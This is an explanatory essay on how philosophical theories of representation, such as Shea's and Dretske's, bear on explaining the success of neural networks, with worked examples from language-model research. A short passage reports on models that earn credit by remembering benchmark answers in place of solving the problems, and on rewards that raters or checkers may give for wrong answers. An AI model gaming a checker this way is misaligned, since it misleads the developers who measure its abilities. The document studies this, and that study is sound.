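By this standard, a state that correlates with cows also correlates with the light that cows reflect, with the pattern that this light makes on the retina, and with grass and milk. Shea narrows these down by asking which correlations explain how the system performs its task functions. In his theory, a task function is an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and under different external conditions. A squirrel reaches a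 bird feeder robustly if it gets there despite wind, falls and obstacles, but a ball that shakes constantly and so ends up at the bottom of a crater doesn't meet this condition, because its shaking isn't a response to anything. Second, something must have stabilised the outcome, so that having produced it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection, learning from feedback and the survival of the organism can all do this. Shea also accepts deliberate design in place of such a history.

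His main example is a machine that moves back and forth along a line and can recharge at one point on it. The table adds invented numbers, with positions in centimetres.

| Internal quantity | What it correlates with | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| r | the machine's position | 20 |
| t | the position of the charger | 60 |
| δ = t − r | the distance to the charger | 40 |
| a = δ/2 | the machine's velocity, in centimetres per second | 20 |

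If the machine updates its velocity once a second, it moves from 20 to 40, then to 50, then to 55. After ten seconds it is less than half a millimetre from the charger. If someone pushes it back to 10, δ becomes 50 and it sets off again.

At first t varies at random, so the machine heads for random places. When it happens to reach the charger, the recharge fixes t at its current value, and from then on the machine keeps returning there. Reaching the charger is now a task function, since the machine does it robustly and a past success explains why.

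Suppose a fault adds 10 to r. The machine stops at 50, where r is 60 and δ is zero, and its battery runs down ten centimetres from the charger. Shea explains this failure by saying that r misrepresents the machine's position. Unlike Dretske's bare definition, Shea's theory allows for error, because the task function makes stopping at 50 a failure.

Shea accepts a surprising consequence of this reliance on history. If an earthquake in a workshop threw together an identical machine, it would move to the same spot just as dependably, but nothing it did would count as success or failure until it had recharged there. Now suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained image classifier. Both networks would label the same pictures correctly using the same visual features. Training explains why one of them has weights that suit the task, but the correlations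 explain how either one succeeds. Once the task is stated, explaining success at it doesn't require the history.

For networks that do have a history, Shea's theory is easier to apply than Dretske's. Dretske's account starts with a state that already correlates with something, and learning then connects that state to behaviour. Shea points out that in a network, the correlations can develop while training is also shaping the outputs.

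### Choosing among the correlations

Even with the task function settled, r correlates with the machine's position, with activity in the sensors that feed into r and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, with brightness. The correlation with brightness helps to explain how the machine reaches its charger only if we add that the light fades with distance along the bench. The correlation with position needs no such addition, so Shea calls it unmediated explanatory information. He holds that this kind of information determines what a state represents. Similarly, certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark things that move, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that such things are often edible insects. Shea therefore favours the direct correlation between the cells' activity and flying food.

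His test, which he regards as fallible, is to hold everything else fixed, make one correlation stronger or weaker, and see how much the system's success changes. Making r follow the brightness more closely would help the machine less than making r follow position more closely, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

The test does not always favor one correlation over another. ALCOVE, a neural network model from 1992, sorts objects into categories. Its input units register features such as size and brightness, its middle units each respond to one particular object, and its output units respond to categories. When a middle unit is active, it is more likely both that a certain object is present and that the object belongs to category A. Strengthening either correlation would improve the sorting equally, because an object mistaken for another member of category A is still sorted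 correctly. Shea concludes that the unit represents the particular object, because this gives each layer a different job and so better explains how the network computes its answer.

What counts as "better" here may depend on what we want from an explanation. In a review of Shea's book, Egan argues that his theory arrives at determinate contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Egan accepts this because, on Egan's view, content is only a gloss. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* extends the claim to all attributions of content to mental states. Shea maintains that causal explanation picks out objective relations of dependence, and adds that if it didn't, every science that relies on it would be in the same position. He also allows some indeterminacy. For example, nothing about the machine determines whether t represents the position of a charger or the position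 of a place worth reaching.

ALCOVE gives Egan's objection some support, because the test doesn't favour either of the two candidates, and researchers have to choose between them by making a judgement about explanations. The dispute matters much less if the aim is to explain success. Researchers don't need to know what the unit represents to find out which objects activate it, how those objects are divided between the categories, or what happens to the sorting when they switch it off.

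Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, also challenges the theory by questioning whether cognitive science aims to explain success. Rupert thinks it aims to explain any behaviour that differs from what chance would produce. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when they list pieces of furniture, and it is hard to say what would make that a success or a failure. In a reply, Shea concedes that much work in cognitive science does not explicitly aim to explain success, but he insists that explaining behaviour is a central concern.

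Rupert's examples are a serious problem for a theory that makes all content depend on a history of success. They are less of a problem for task-relative explanation, which starts from a stated norm. The correlations that explain a network's correct answers also explain its mistakes, and the norm only determines which answers are correct.

### From the unit to the cue, and from the cue to the world

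An invented classifier shows how much of a network's success can depend on things outside it. The network labels pictures "positive" or "negative", and the two classes are equally common. Stripes occur in 90% of positive pictures and 10% of negative ones. One unit detects stripes, and it is active for 95% of pictures with stripes and 5% of those without. The network answers "positive" whenever this unit is active.

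Of 1,000 positive pictures, 900 have stripes. The unit is active for 855 of these and for 5 of the 100 without stripes, so the network classifies 860 correctly. Of 1,000 negative pictures, 100 have stripes. The unit is active for 95 of these and for 45 of the 900 without stripes, so the network misclassifies 140 and classifies 860 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 86%.

Suppose the same network receives pictures from a place where stripes are equally common in both classes. The unit is then active as often for negative pictures as for positive ones, and accuracy falls to 50%. The weights have not changed, and the unit detects stripes as well as before.

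A formula separates the two things on which accuracy depends:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · (h − f) · (p − q)

Here h and f are the unit's rates of hits and false alarms, and p and q are the shares of positive and negative pictures that have stripes. For the first place, the formula gives ½ + ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.86. For the second, p − q is zero, so the quality of the detector makes no difference. The formula assumes that the classes are equally common and that the unit responds to the class only through the stripes.

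The term (h − f) connects the unit to a feature of the input, and the weights determine how the unit responds to any given picture. The term (p − q) connects that feature to the class, and the environment determines its value. The hit rate also depends partly on the environment, because 95% is an average over many pictures. If fog made the stripes faint, the hit rate would fall even though the weights stayed the same.

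Detecting stripes better raises accuracy only where stripes are more common in positive pictures than in negative ones. A perfect detector would raise accuracy from 86% to 90% in the first place and leave it at 50% in the second. In a third place, where stripes occurred in 10% of positive pictures and 90% of negative ones, the original network would be right only 14% of the time, and a perfect detector would lower that to 10%.

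To explain the 86%, a researcher has to study both the weights and the pictures. The researcher needs the pictures to tell whether the cue is useful, as with the edge detector in the tiled world, and the weights to tell whether this network relies on it.

Shea's preference for unmediated correlations is less helpful here. The unit's activity correlates directly with the positive class, and this may be the right basis for saying what the unit represents. But that correlation disappears in the place where accuracy falls to 50%. The indirect explanation, through stripes, shows why it disappears there and where else it would.

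The example also shows the drop in probability along a chain, which worried Dretske. In the first place, an active unit makes stripes 95% probable, and stripes make the positive class 90% probable, but an active unit makes the positive class only 86% probable. An explanation of success can simply include that drop in the calculation.

### Correlations inside language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a version of Shea's theory to argue that in some cases language models do more than look up memorised patterns. The argument rests on four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

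Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the stripes example, the uncertainty about a picture's class is one bit. Knowing whether the unit is active reduces this to about 0.58 bits, so the unit carries about 0.42 bits of information about the class. When stripes are equally common in both classes, the unit carries no information about the class, though it still carries information about stripes.

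Carrying information is not enough, because the information may go unused. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to navigate. We can test whether a system uses some information by altering the state that carries it and seeing whether behaviour changes to match.

Yetman disagrees with Shea about the role of success. A map is still a map even if someone always holds it upside down and so robustly gets lost. Similarly, if a programmer swaps the stripes network's answers so that the unit produces "negative" when active, the network's accuracy in the first location drops to 14%, but the unit still detects stripes. What a unit detects therefore doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right, though an explanation of success also has to include how the network uses the unit.

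Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world. The answer affects which correlations an explanation needs. A model can use regularities in how people write to complete "The streets were wet because it had been" with "raining", whether or not any rain fell. If a user asks whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday, a correct answer also depends on how well the text available to the model matches the weather there.

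Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the philosophy of content to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by checking whether inputs that one model encodes similarly are also encoded similarly by the other. They found that agreement grows as models become larger and more capable, even between models of text and models of images. They proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

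Landau and Keren reply that such agreement doesn't establish what the models represent. A state that correlates with dogs may also correlate with a pattern of light or with the occasional badly lit horse, and two models can share all of these correlations. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, much as a longer list of coin tosses is more likely to contain a match for ten labels. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some agreement at a more local level remained.

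Genuine agreement between networks would not settle the matter either. A hundred networks that all detected stripes would agree closely, but they would all fall to 50% in the same place. Landau and Keren recommend studying what particular states contribute to particular tasks, which is more likely to uncover such a shared weakness.

### Asthma and the pneumonia records

Stripes stop being a useful cue when the pictures come from a different source. People can also weaken a correlation by acting on the network's predictions.

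*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, whose rules people could read, learned from one set of records that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

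This pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

The correlation between asthma and survival had a stable cause in the way hospitals treated asthmatic patients, so it would have held for new patients as long as that practice continued. Checking the predictions against further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if doctors had used the predictions to decide who should stay in hospital, they might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made the predictions true.

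Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all patients die. The records reflect only the 5% death rate, so a network trained on them will rank asthmatic patients among the safest. If doctors then send them home, four times as many will die as the network predicted.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers knew ways to correct the asthma problem but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. The project chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

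Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model gives each feature a separate score, which people can plot and edit. It learned the same thing about asthma, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspected that earlier or more intensive care was again the reason. They warned against interpreting any of these scores as causal effects.

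Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how likely patients are to die with the care they usually get, and asthma does predict a lower risk. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know how likely the patient is to die without that care.

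## What task a trained network performs

The insurer and the doctor judge the same pneumonia model by different norms. A language model can be judged by even more norms, because its developers and users want different things from it. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checkers approve of. Its users want translations, computer code and advice.

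### One answer under four norms

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered 30 when asked to count the letters in a list of 29 letters. The table gives four tasks that GPT-4 might have been performing.

| Task | Correct response | Possible explanation of "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the training loss | Probabilities that match how often each token comes next in such texts | "30" is more common in text than "29" |
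| Modelling the process that produced the text | Probabilities based on the right beliefs about the writer | The prompt resembles the work of writers who round |
| Doing what later training rewards | An answer that a rater or checker approves | Raters rarely checked the count |
| Doing what the user asks | 29 | GPT-4 miscounted |

There is good evidence for the explanation in the top row. Those in the middle two rows are guesses, included to show what such an explanation would look like.

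Judged by the training loss, "30" isn't even a complete response, because the loss scores the network's probabilities and not the token that a later step picks. Suppose that 70% of writers who list 29 letters report the number exactly and the other 30% round it to 30. (These figures are invented.) A model then gets the lowest average loss by giving 0.7 to "29" and 0.3 to "30":

−0.7 · log 0.7 − 0.3 · log 0.3 ≈ 0.61

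A model that gave a probability of 0.99 to "29" and 0.01 to "30" would have an average loss of about 1.39, but a user who wanted the right count would much prefer it.

Modelling the process requires more than giving one token the right probability. One model might give "30" a probability of 0.3 by modelling 30% of writers as always rounding, and another by modelling every writer as rounding 30% of the time. They have the same loss on this token. But if the writer puts "30" and then lists another 41 letters, the first model should now give "40" a probability of 1, while the second should still give "41" a probability of 0.7. Over long texts, the model that has the process right gets a lower loss, so the tasks of predicting tokens and modelling the process tend to converge.

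Later training has its own objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses training in which a model samples answers to questions and a program labels them correct or incorrect. Several common methods turn out to maximise the average, over all questions, of

h(p)

where p is the probability that a sampled answer is labelled correct and h is some increasing function. If h(p) = p, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on one question is worth as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 on another. Methods that keep sampling until they find a correct answer have an h close to log p, which makes the first improvement worth about 35 times as much as the second. Two developers could therefore agree on every label and still train for different goals.

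The labels can also miss what the developers wanted. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that researchers use to measure mathematical reasoning. The intended task is to solve the problems, but a checker that compares only final numbers would give equal credit for remembering the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a model trained with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. On 100 of the MATH-500 problems, the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in the final answers both before and after this training, which suggests that it remembered them. On newly generated ten-step calculations, the probabilities were more spread out, and the random rewards had no useful effect.

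We can't tell which of the four is the network's real task by inspecting its weights. On Shea's account, the network's task functions would include outcomes that training stabilised, such as predicting text and earning rewards, but perhaps not fulfilling a request that nobody made during training. Someone who wants to explain a network's success can measure it against any of the four, as long as they use the same one throughout.

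Ku and colleagues, who divide the study of language models among Marr's levels, treat the training objective as the model's task. They put it at the computational level because people wrote it down and understand it well. They treat error patterns and similarity judgements as evidence about the algorithmic level, and place groups of units at the implementational level. Their account of the computational level is incomplete. The objective sets a standard for performance, but Marr also asked why a computation suits its task, and for a language model the answer depends on regularities in text. Unlike the user's request, the objective shaped the weights, so it may help predict where a model will fail at other tasks.

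### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem a language model has to solve in terms of its training task (predicting the next word), its training distribution (internet text) and its architecture. McCoy and colleagues expect problems when people use the model for something else. They compare this to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and causes trouble for those that walk on two.

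Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding is deterministic, so the probability of the hidden sentence should make no difference. To see why it might, treat the model as looking for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

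The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of getting this coded message from that sentence. The second is the prior, the probability of the sentence before anyone has seen the message. Only one sentence encodes to a given message, so the likelihood should be zero for all the others, and the prior should have no effect. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly zero, and any remaining uncertainty allows the prior to influence the result.

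In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose it estimated the likelihood for "chanted" to be 20 times that for "changed", but the sentence with "changed" was 1,000 times more probable in ordinary text. Then "changed" would be 50 times more probable overall. If the likelihood for "chanted" had been 5,000 times higher instead, "chanted" would have been 5 times more probable overall.

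McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions. Models should do better when the correct output is probable text. They should do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal complexity, because less training on a task makes their likelihoods noisier. The probability of the input should also matter, but less often, since networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

The experiments covered five models and eleven tasks, most of which a short computer program could do perfectly. For the sentence tasks, the most probable outputs came from a news site. The researchers used a language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the results to get the least probable outputs, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used 100 examples per condition in most tasks and asked for answers directly, without prompting the models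 to work in steps. These are some of GPT-4's scores, with the figures for counting letters from Ku and colleagues:

| Task | Easier condition | Score | Harder condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | the answer is 30 | 97% | the answer is 29 | 17% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | probable sentence | 51% | improbable sentence | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | probable answer | 97% | improbable answer | 53% |
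| Swapping each article with the word before it | probable answer | 83% | improbable answer | 2% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | probable input | 21% | improbable input | 11% |
| Writing Pig Latin | most common variant | 42% | rare variant | 23% |

The frequency of a task mattered just as much. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and in internet text it is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. When it failed, it often produced well-known text, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech for one message with a shift of 10. This fits the Bayesian argument, because a model with no information about the likelihood can rely only on its prior.

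It also had trouble with a rare calculation. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Some of these effects are better evidence than others for the role of next-word prediction in particular. The effect of rare tasks is weak evidence because, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, almost any system that learns from examples does better with more practice. They also expect any model of text, however trained, to favour probable sentences. The pull towards probable answers is stronger evidence, since it appears within a single cipher. The counting scores also help, because GPT-4 was far worse at counting a list of 29 than a list of 30, even though the shorter list is slightly easier to count.

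An ideal predictor that had learned the cipher would decode "chanted" correctly, so the training task explains the errors only in combination with noisy estimates. We can predict the direction of the errors from the task, but not their size or the method a model uses. Claude 3, which also learned by predicting text, decoded several of the rare shifts well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had a more general strategy than the other models.

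### Models trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long hidden text before answering. One might expect training for reasoning to remove the effect, because it rewards right answers rather than probable text.

o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than its predecessors on rare tasks, and at first it seemed to do as well on them as on common tasks. Since many of the scores were close to 100%, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was worse at sorting the words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally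 well when the sentence was highly probable, but it did better with 13 on less probable sentences.

The length of the hidden text also measured difficulty. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias. Writing out the steps is itself text generation, which favours probable text, and the model may also be more likely to produce chains of steps that lead to plausible-looking answers.

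Later results are broadly consistent with this. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes Atbash, a cipher that swaps a with z, b with y and so on. It resembles a shift cipher but appears less often in training text. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model trained to reason, did much better on it than GPT-4o, a larger model without that training, so reasoning seems to help with unfamiliar substitutions. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also lacked that training, did better than o4-mini, so reasoning training is not the only way to get better at them.

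*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested an automatic method for writing better task instructions. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the new instructions explained how to continue from "a" to "z" when counting back. If so, some of the models' trouble with rare shifts came from not applying a procedure they could follow when told to.

Two other projects extend the approach. Nobody outside the companies knows what the leading models trained on, so any claim that a task is rare has to rely on public data as a substitute. McCoy and colleagues counted examples in large public collections of web text, while *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses programming languages with between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tries to isolate the prior.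 It gives small models random strings of letters and asks which shift produced them. Random strings provide no evidence for any shift, so if a model consistently picks some shifts more often than others, the preference must come from the model.

On this evidence, reasoning training greatly reduces the penalty for rare tasks but reduces the penalty for improbable answers less. All the reasoning models in these comparisons date from before mid-2025. Stronger models may decode every message correctly, and any remaining bias would then show up only on harder examples or in the number of tokens they use.

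### Beliefs about a hidden process

The Bayesian argument compares a model with an ideal reasoner. Ku and colleagues recommend such comparisons even for systems that only roughly approximate the ideal, because the departures from it need to be explained at the other levels. For example, researchers have used a simple Bayesian model to infer from GPT-4's predictions the prior it seems to have about how long various things last. In another comparison, language models that reasoned in steps nearly always chose the gamble with the highest expected value, but without the steps their choices were noisy and sometimes didn't depend on the probabilities at all.

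These comparisons concern behaviour, but an ideal solution can also predict what is inside a network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests such a prediction on networks trained to continue sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a visible token with each move.

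One example process has three states. From S₀ the process always emits 0 and moves to S₁. From S₁ it always emits 1 and moves to S_R. From S_R it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. The output therefore follows the pattern 0, 1, random, 0, 1, random, and so on, but an observer who arrives in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle the process is.

The observer's belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state. "Belief" here means only this list. After a token x, the ideal update is

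η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where the entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. An observer who starts with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and sees a 0 can rule out S₁ as the starting state. Starting from S₀ contributes ⅓ to S₁, and starting from S_R contributes ⅓ × ½ = ⅙ to S₀. This gives (⅙, ⅓, 0), and dividing by the total of ½ gives (⅓, ⅔, 0).

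| Tokens seen | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | (⅓, ⅔, 0) | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | ¼ |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose the information that distinguishes the two rows. A transformer might not need to keep this information, because it can use the earlier tokens to recompute its prediction at each position. Shai and colleagues still predicted that it would represent the full belief state.

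Their main test used a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states. Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The ideal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in that triangle, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They then fitted a linear map from these 64 numbers to the ideal beliefs:

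b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the activation vector, b is the ideal belief, and W and c are fitted constants. Plotting the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

A flexible enough fit might produce a triangle from any data, so the researchers ran controls. A map fitted on 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they assigned the ideal beliefs to the wrong sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

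The researchers used another process to test whether the network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for predicting the next token. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The ideal observer has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern wasn't in the last layer but appeared when the researchers combined all the layers, which makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction.

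*What Should Embeddings Embed?* generalizes the idea, arguing that the internal vectors of such models correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to the future. In some settings, including processes with hidden states, the summary is a probability distribution that people can interpret.

### From toy processes to language

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once. A single belief about ten variables with three values each needs a probability for each of 59,049 combinations. Ten separate beliefs need only 30 numbers, and they lose no information if the variables are independent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) develops the theory for such cases. According to *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), it found that a transformer trained on several hidden processes at once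 learns a separate belief for each, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. *Planting* generated natural-looking text governed by a hidden variable with eight values, and a small transformer trained on that text also tracked the belief state.

Longer training does not always bring a network's beliefs closer to the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. Predictions and belief representations improved together, each roughly following a power law. But when one network was trained for 100 million steps, the error in its beliefs stopped falling, rose and then began to level off.

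A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby representation that it can express. If its representation approaches α while the ideal is β, the squared error will level off at ‖β − α‖², and the error may dip below that first if the path to α passes close to β. Farrugia-Roberts used this reasoning to predict the plateau before it appeared, though a simple model based on it didn't fit the error curve in detail. Farrugia-Roberts also warns that the results show only a correlation, so better representations may not have caused the better predictions.

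There is much less evidence for a commercial language model. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind English, so there are no ideal beliefs to compare with the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B language model for groups of internal features arranged like the corners of a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and found 13 candidates. Such a shape can arise when several features happen to cover it, in which case a point's position among the corners predicts nothing beyond what a single feature does. Position was clearly the better predictor in three of the groups for points near the corners, and in four for points in the interior. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

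### Surprisal and the reading of sentences

The training loss on a token, −log p, is called surprisal in psychology. Surprisal Theory holds that the effort needed to read a word is proportional to its surprisal, so less predictable words should take more effort. Many researchers regard this as a computational-level theory. The formula includes only the word and its context, so it seems not to depend on how a reader or a language model represents them.

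Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) reject this view in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with people who had supplied the last words of sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then examined provisional predictions from each layer to see how the models reached their final ones. The probability of a likely word grew gradually in Pythia but changed sharply at the end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of symbols, while GPT-2's predictions were mostly common words in every layer.

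They conclude that surprisal values from different models are not interchangeable, and that choosing a model commits a researcher to a particular algorithm. But Marr's distinction between levels allows models to reach nearly the same probabilities by different steps. The comparison of layers shows that these models differ at the algorithmic level, but it doesn't show that they differ at the computational level.

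A better argument concerns the "why" half of Marr's first level. A formula that fits reading times doesn't explain why a reader should compute it. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point to the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading times that over 120 papers have cited. Its original release misaligned the times with the text by one word. Analyses based on surprisal still seemed successful, even though they linked each word's surprisal to the time spent on a neighbouring word. This may be partly because effort often carries over from one word to the next. Even so, a good fit was clearly not strong evidence for a theory about particular words.

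For a language model, in contrast, low surprisal is the norm of the training task, and regularities in the text make it achievable.

### Rules that a network only approximates

Some of those regularities come from systems of rules, such as grammar, arithmetic and programming languages. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that such a system can be the right computational-level account of a network, meaning a description of the problem it learned to solve, even if the network doesn't contain that system. On this view, behaviour that fits the rules of logic does not show that anything inside the network applies them, because the network may solve the problem approximately by other means.

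They point out that these networks all learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, and that this training seems critical to their rule-like behaviour. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and they mostly obeyed the rules of syntax. Memorised sentences can't explain this, but the fact that GPT-2 learned to approximate English grammar at least partly explains it.

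The difficulty is to say how good an approximation has to be. Numbering the letters from 0 to 25, the rule for decoding a shift of n is

plain letter = (coded letter − n) mod 26

This rule defines the correct answer for every shift. It also partly describes what GPT-4 does with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, fewer than 3% of GPT-4's answers are correct, so the rule describes only what the user wanted. A set of fixed letter pairs for each of the three common shifts (a with n, b with o and so on for a shift of 13) would fit GPT-4's scores better and correctly predict failure on the other shifts. The general rule is a better candidate for Claude 3, which succeeds with some of the rare shifts, though a larger set of letter pairs would produce the same answers.

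## Experiments on which correlations networks rely on

Researchers can test whether a transformer finds the subject or copies the number of the first noun by giving it a sentence that begins "Near the cabinets the key", where the first method produces a singular verb and the second a plural one. They test many kinds of networks this way. They find two regularities that give the same answers in the training distribution, build cases where the two give different answers, and see which one the network's answers match.

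Ordinary test scores are a poor way to tell which correlations a network relies on. Suppose an animal's outline and the texture of its skin or fur each identify it correctly in 95% of photographs, and that they fail independently. A network that used only outlines and a network that used only texture would both score 95%, and they would give the same answer on at least 90% of the photographs. But they would disagree on a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

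A shortcut is a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training distribution but fails under conditions that users care about. Fur, for example, may be a good cue for sorting wildlife photographs but a shortcut for sorting children's drawings.

### Cats with elephant skin

In the 2010s, many researchers believed that image classifiers recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image much as Marr and Hildreth's detector does. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes.

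The first experiments used silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape and remove its texture. The networks did much worse than people. But the networks had not been trained on pictures of this kind, and CNNs often perform poorly after any large change in the type of image, so the result did not show which cue they used on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned to style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, each with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. They used only source photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue before it was mixed with a conflicting one.

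People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong, which is reasonable, since no norm determines whether a cat with elephant skin is a cat. The experiment measures which cue an answer follows, not accuracy. Its score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

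| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture predicts ImageNet classes well. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so for 92.9%.

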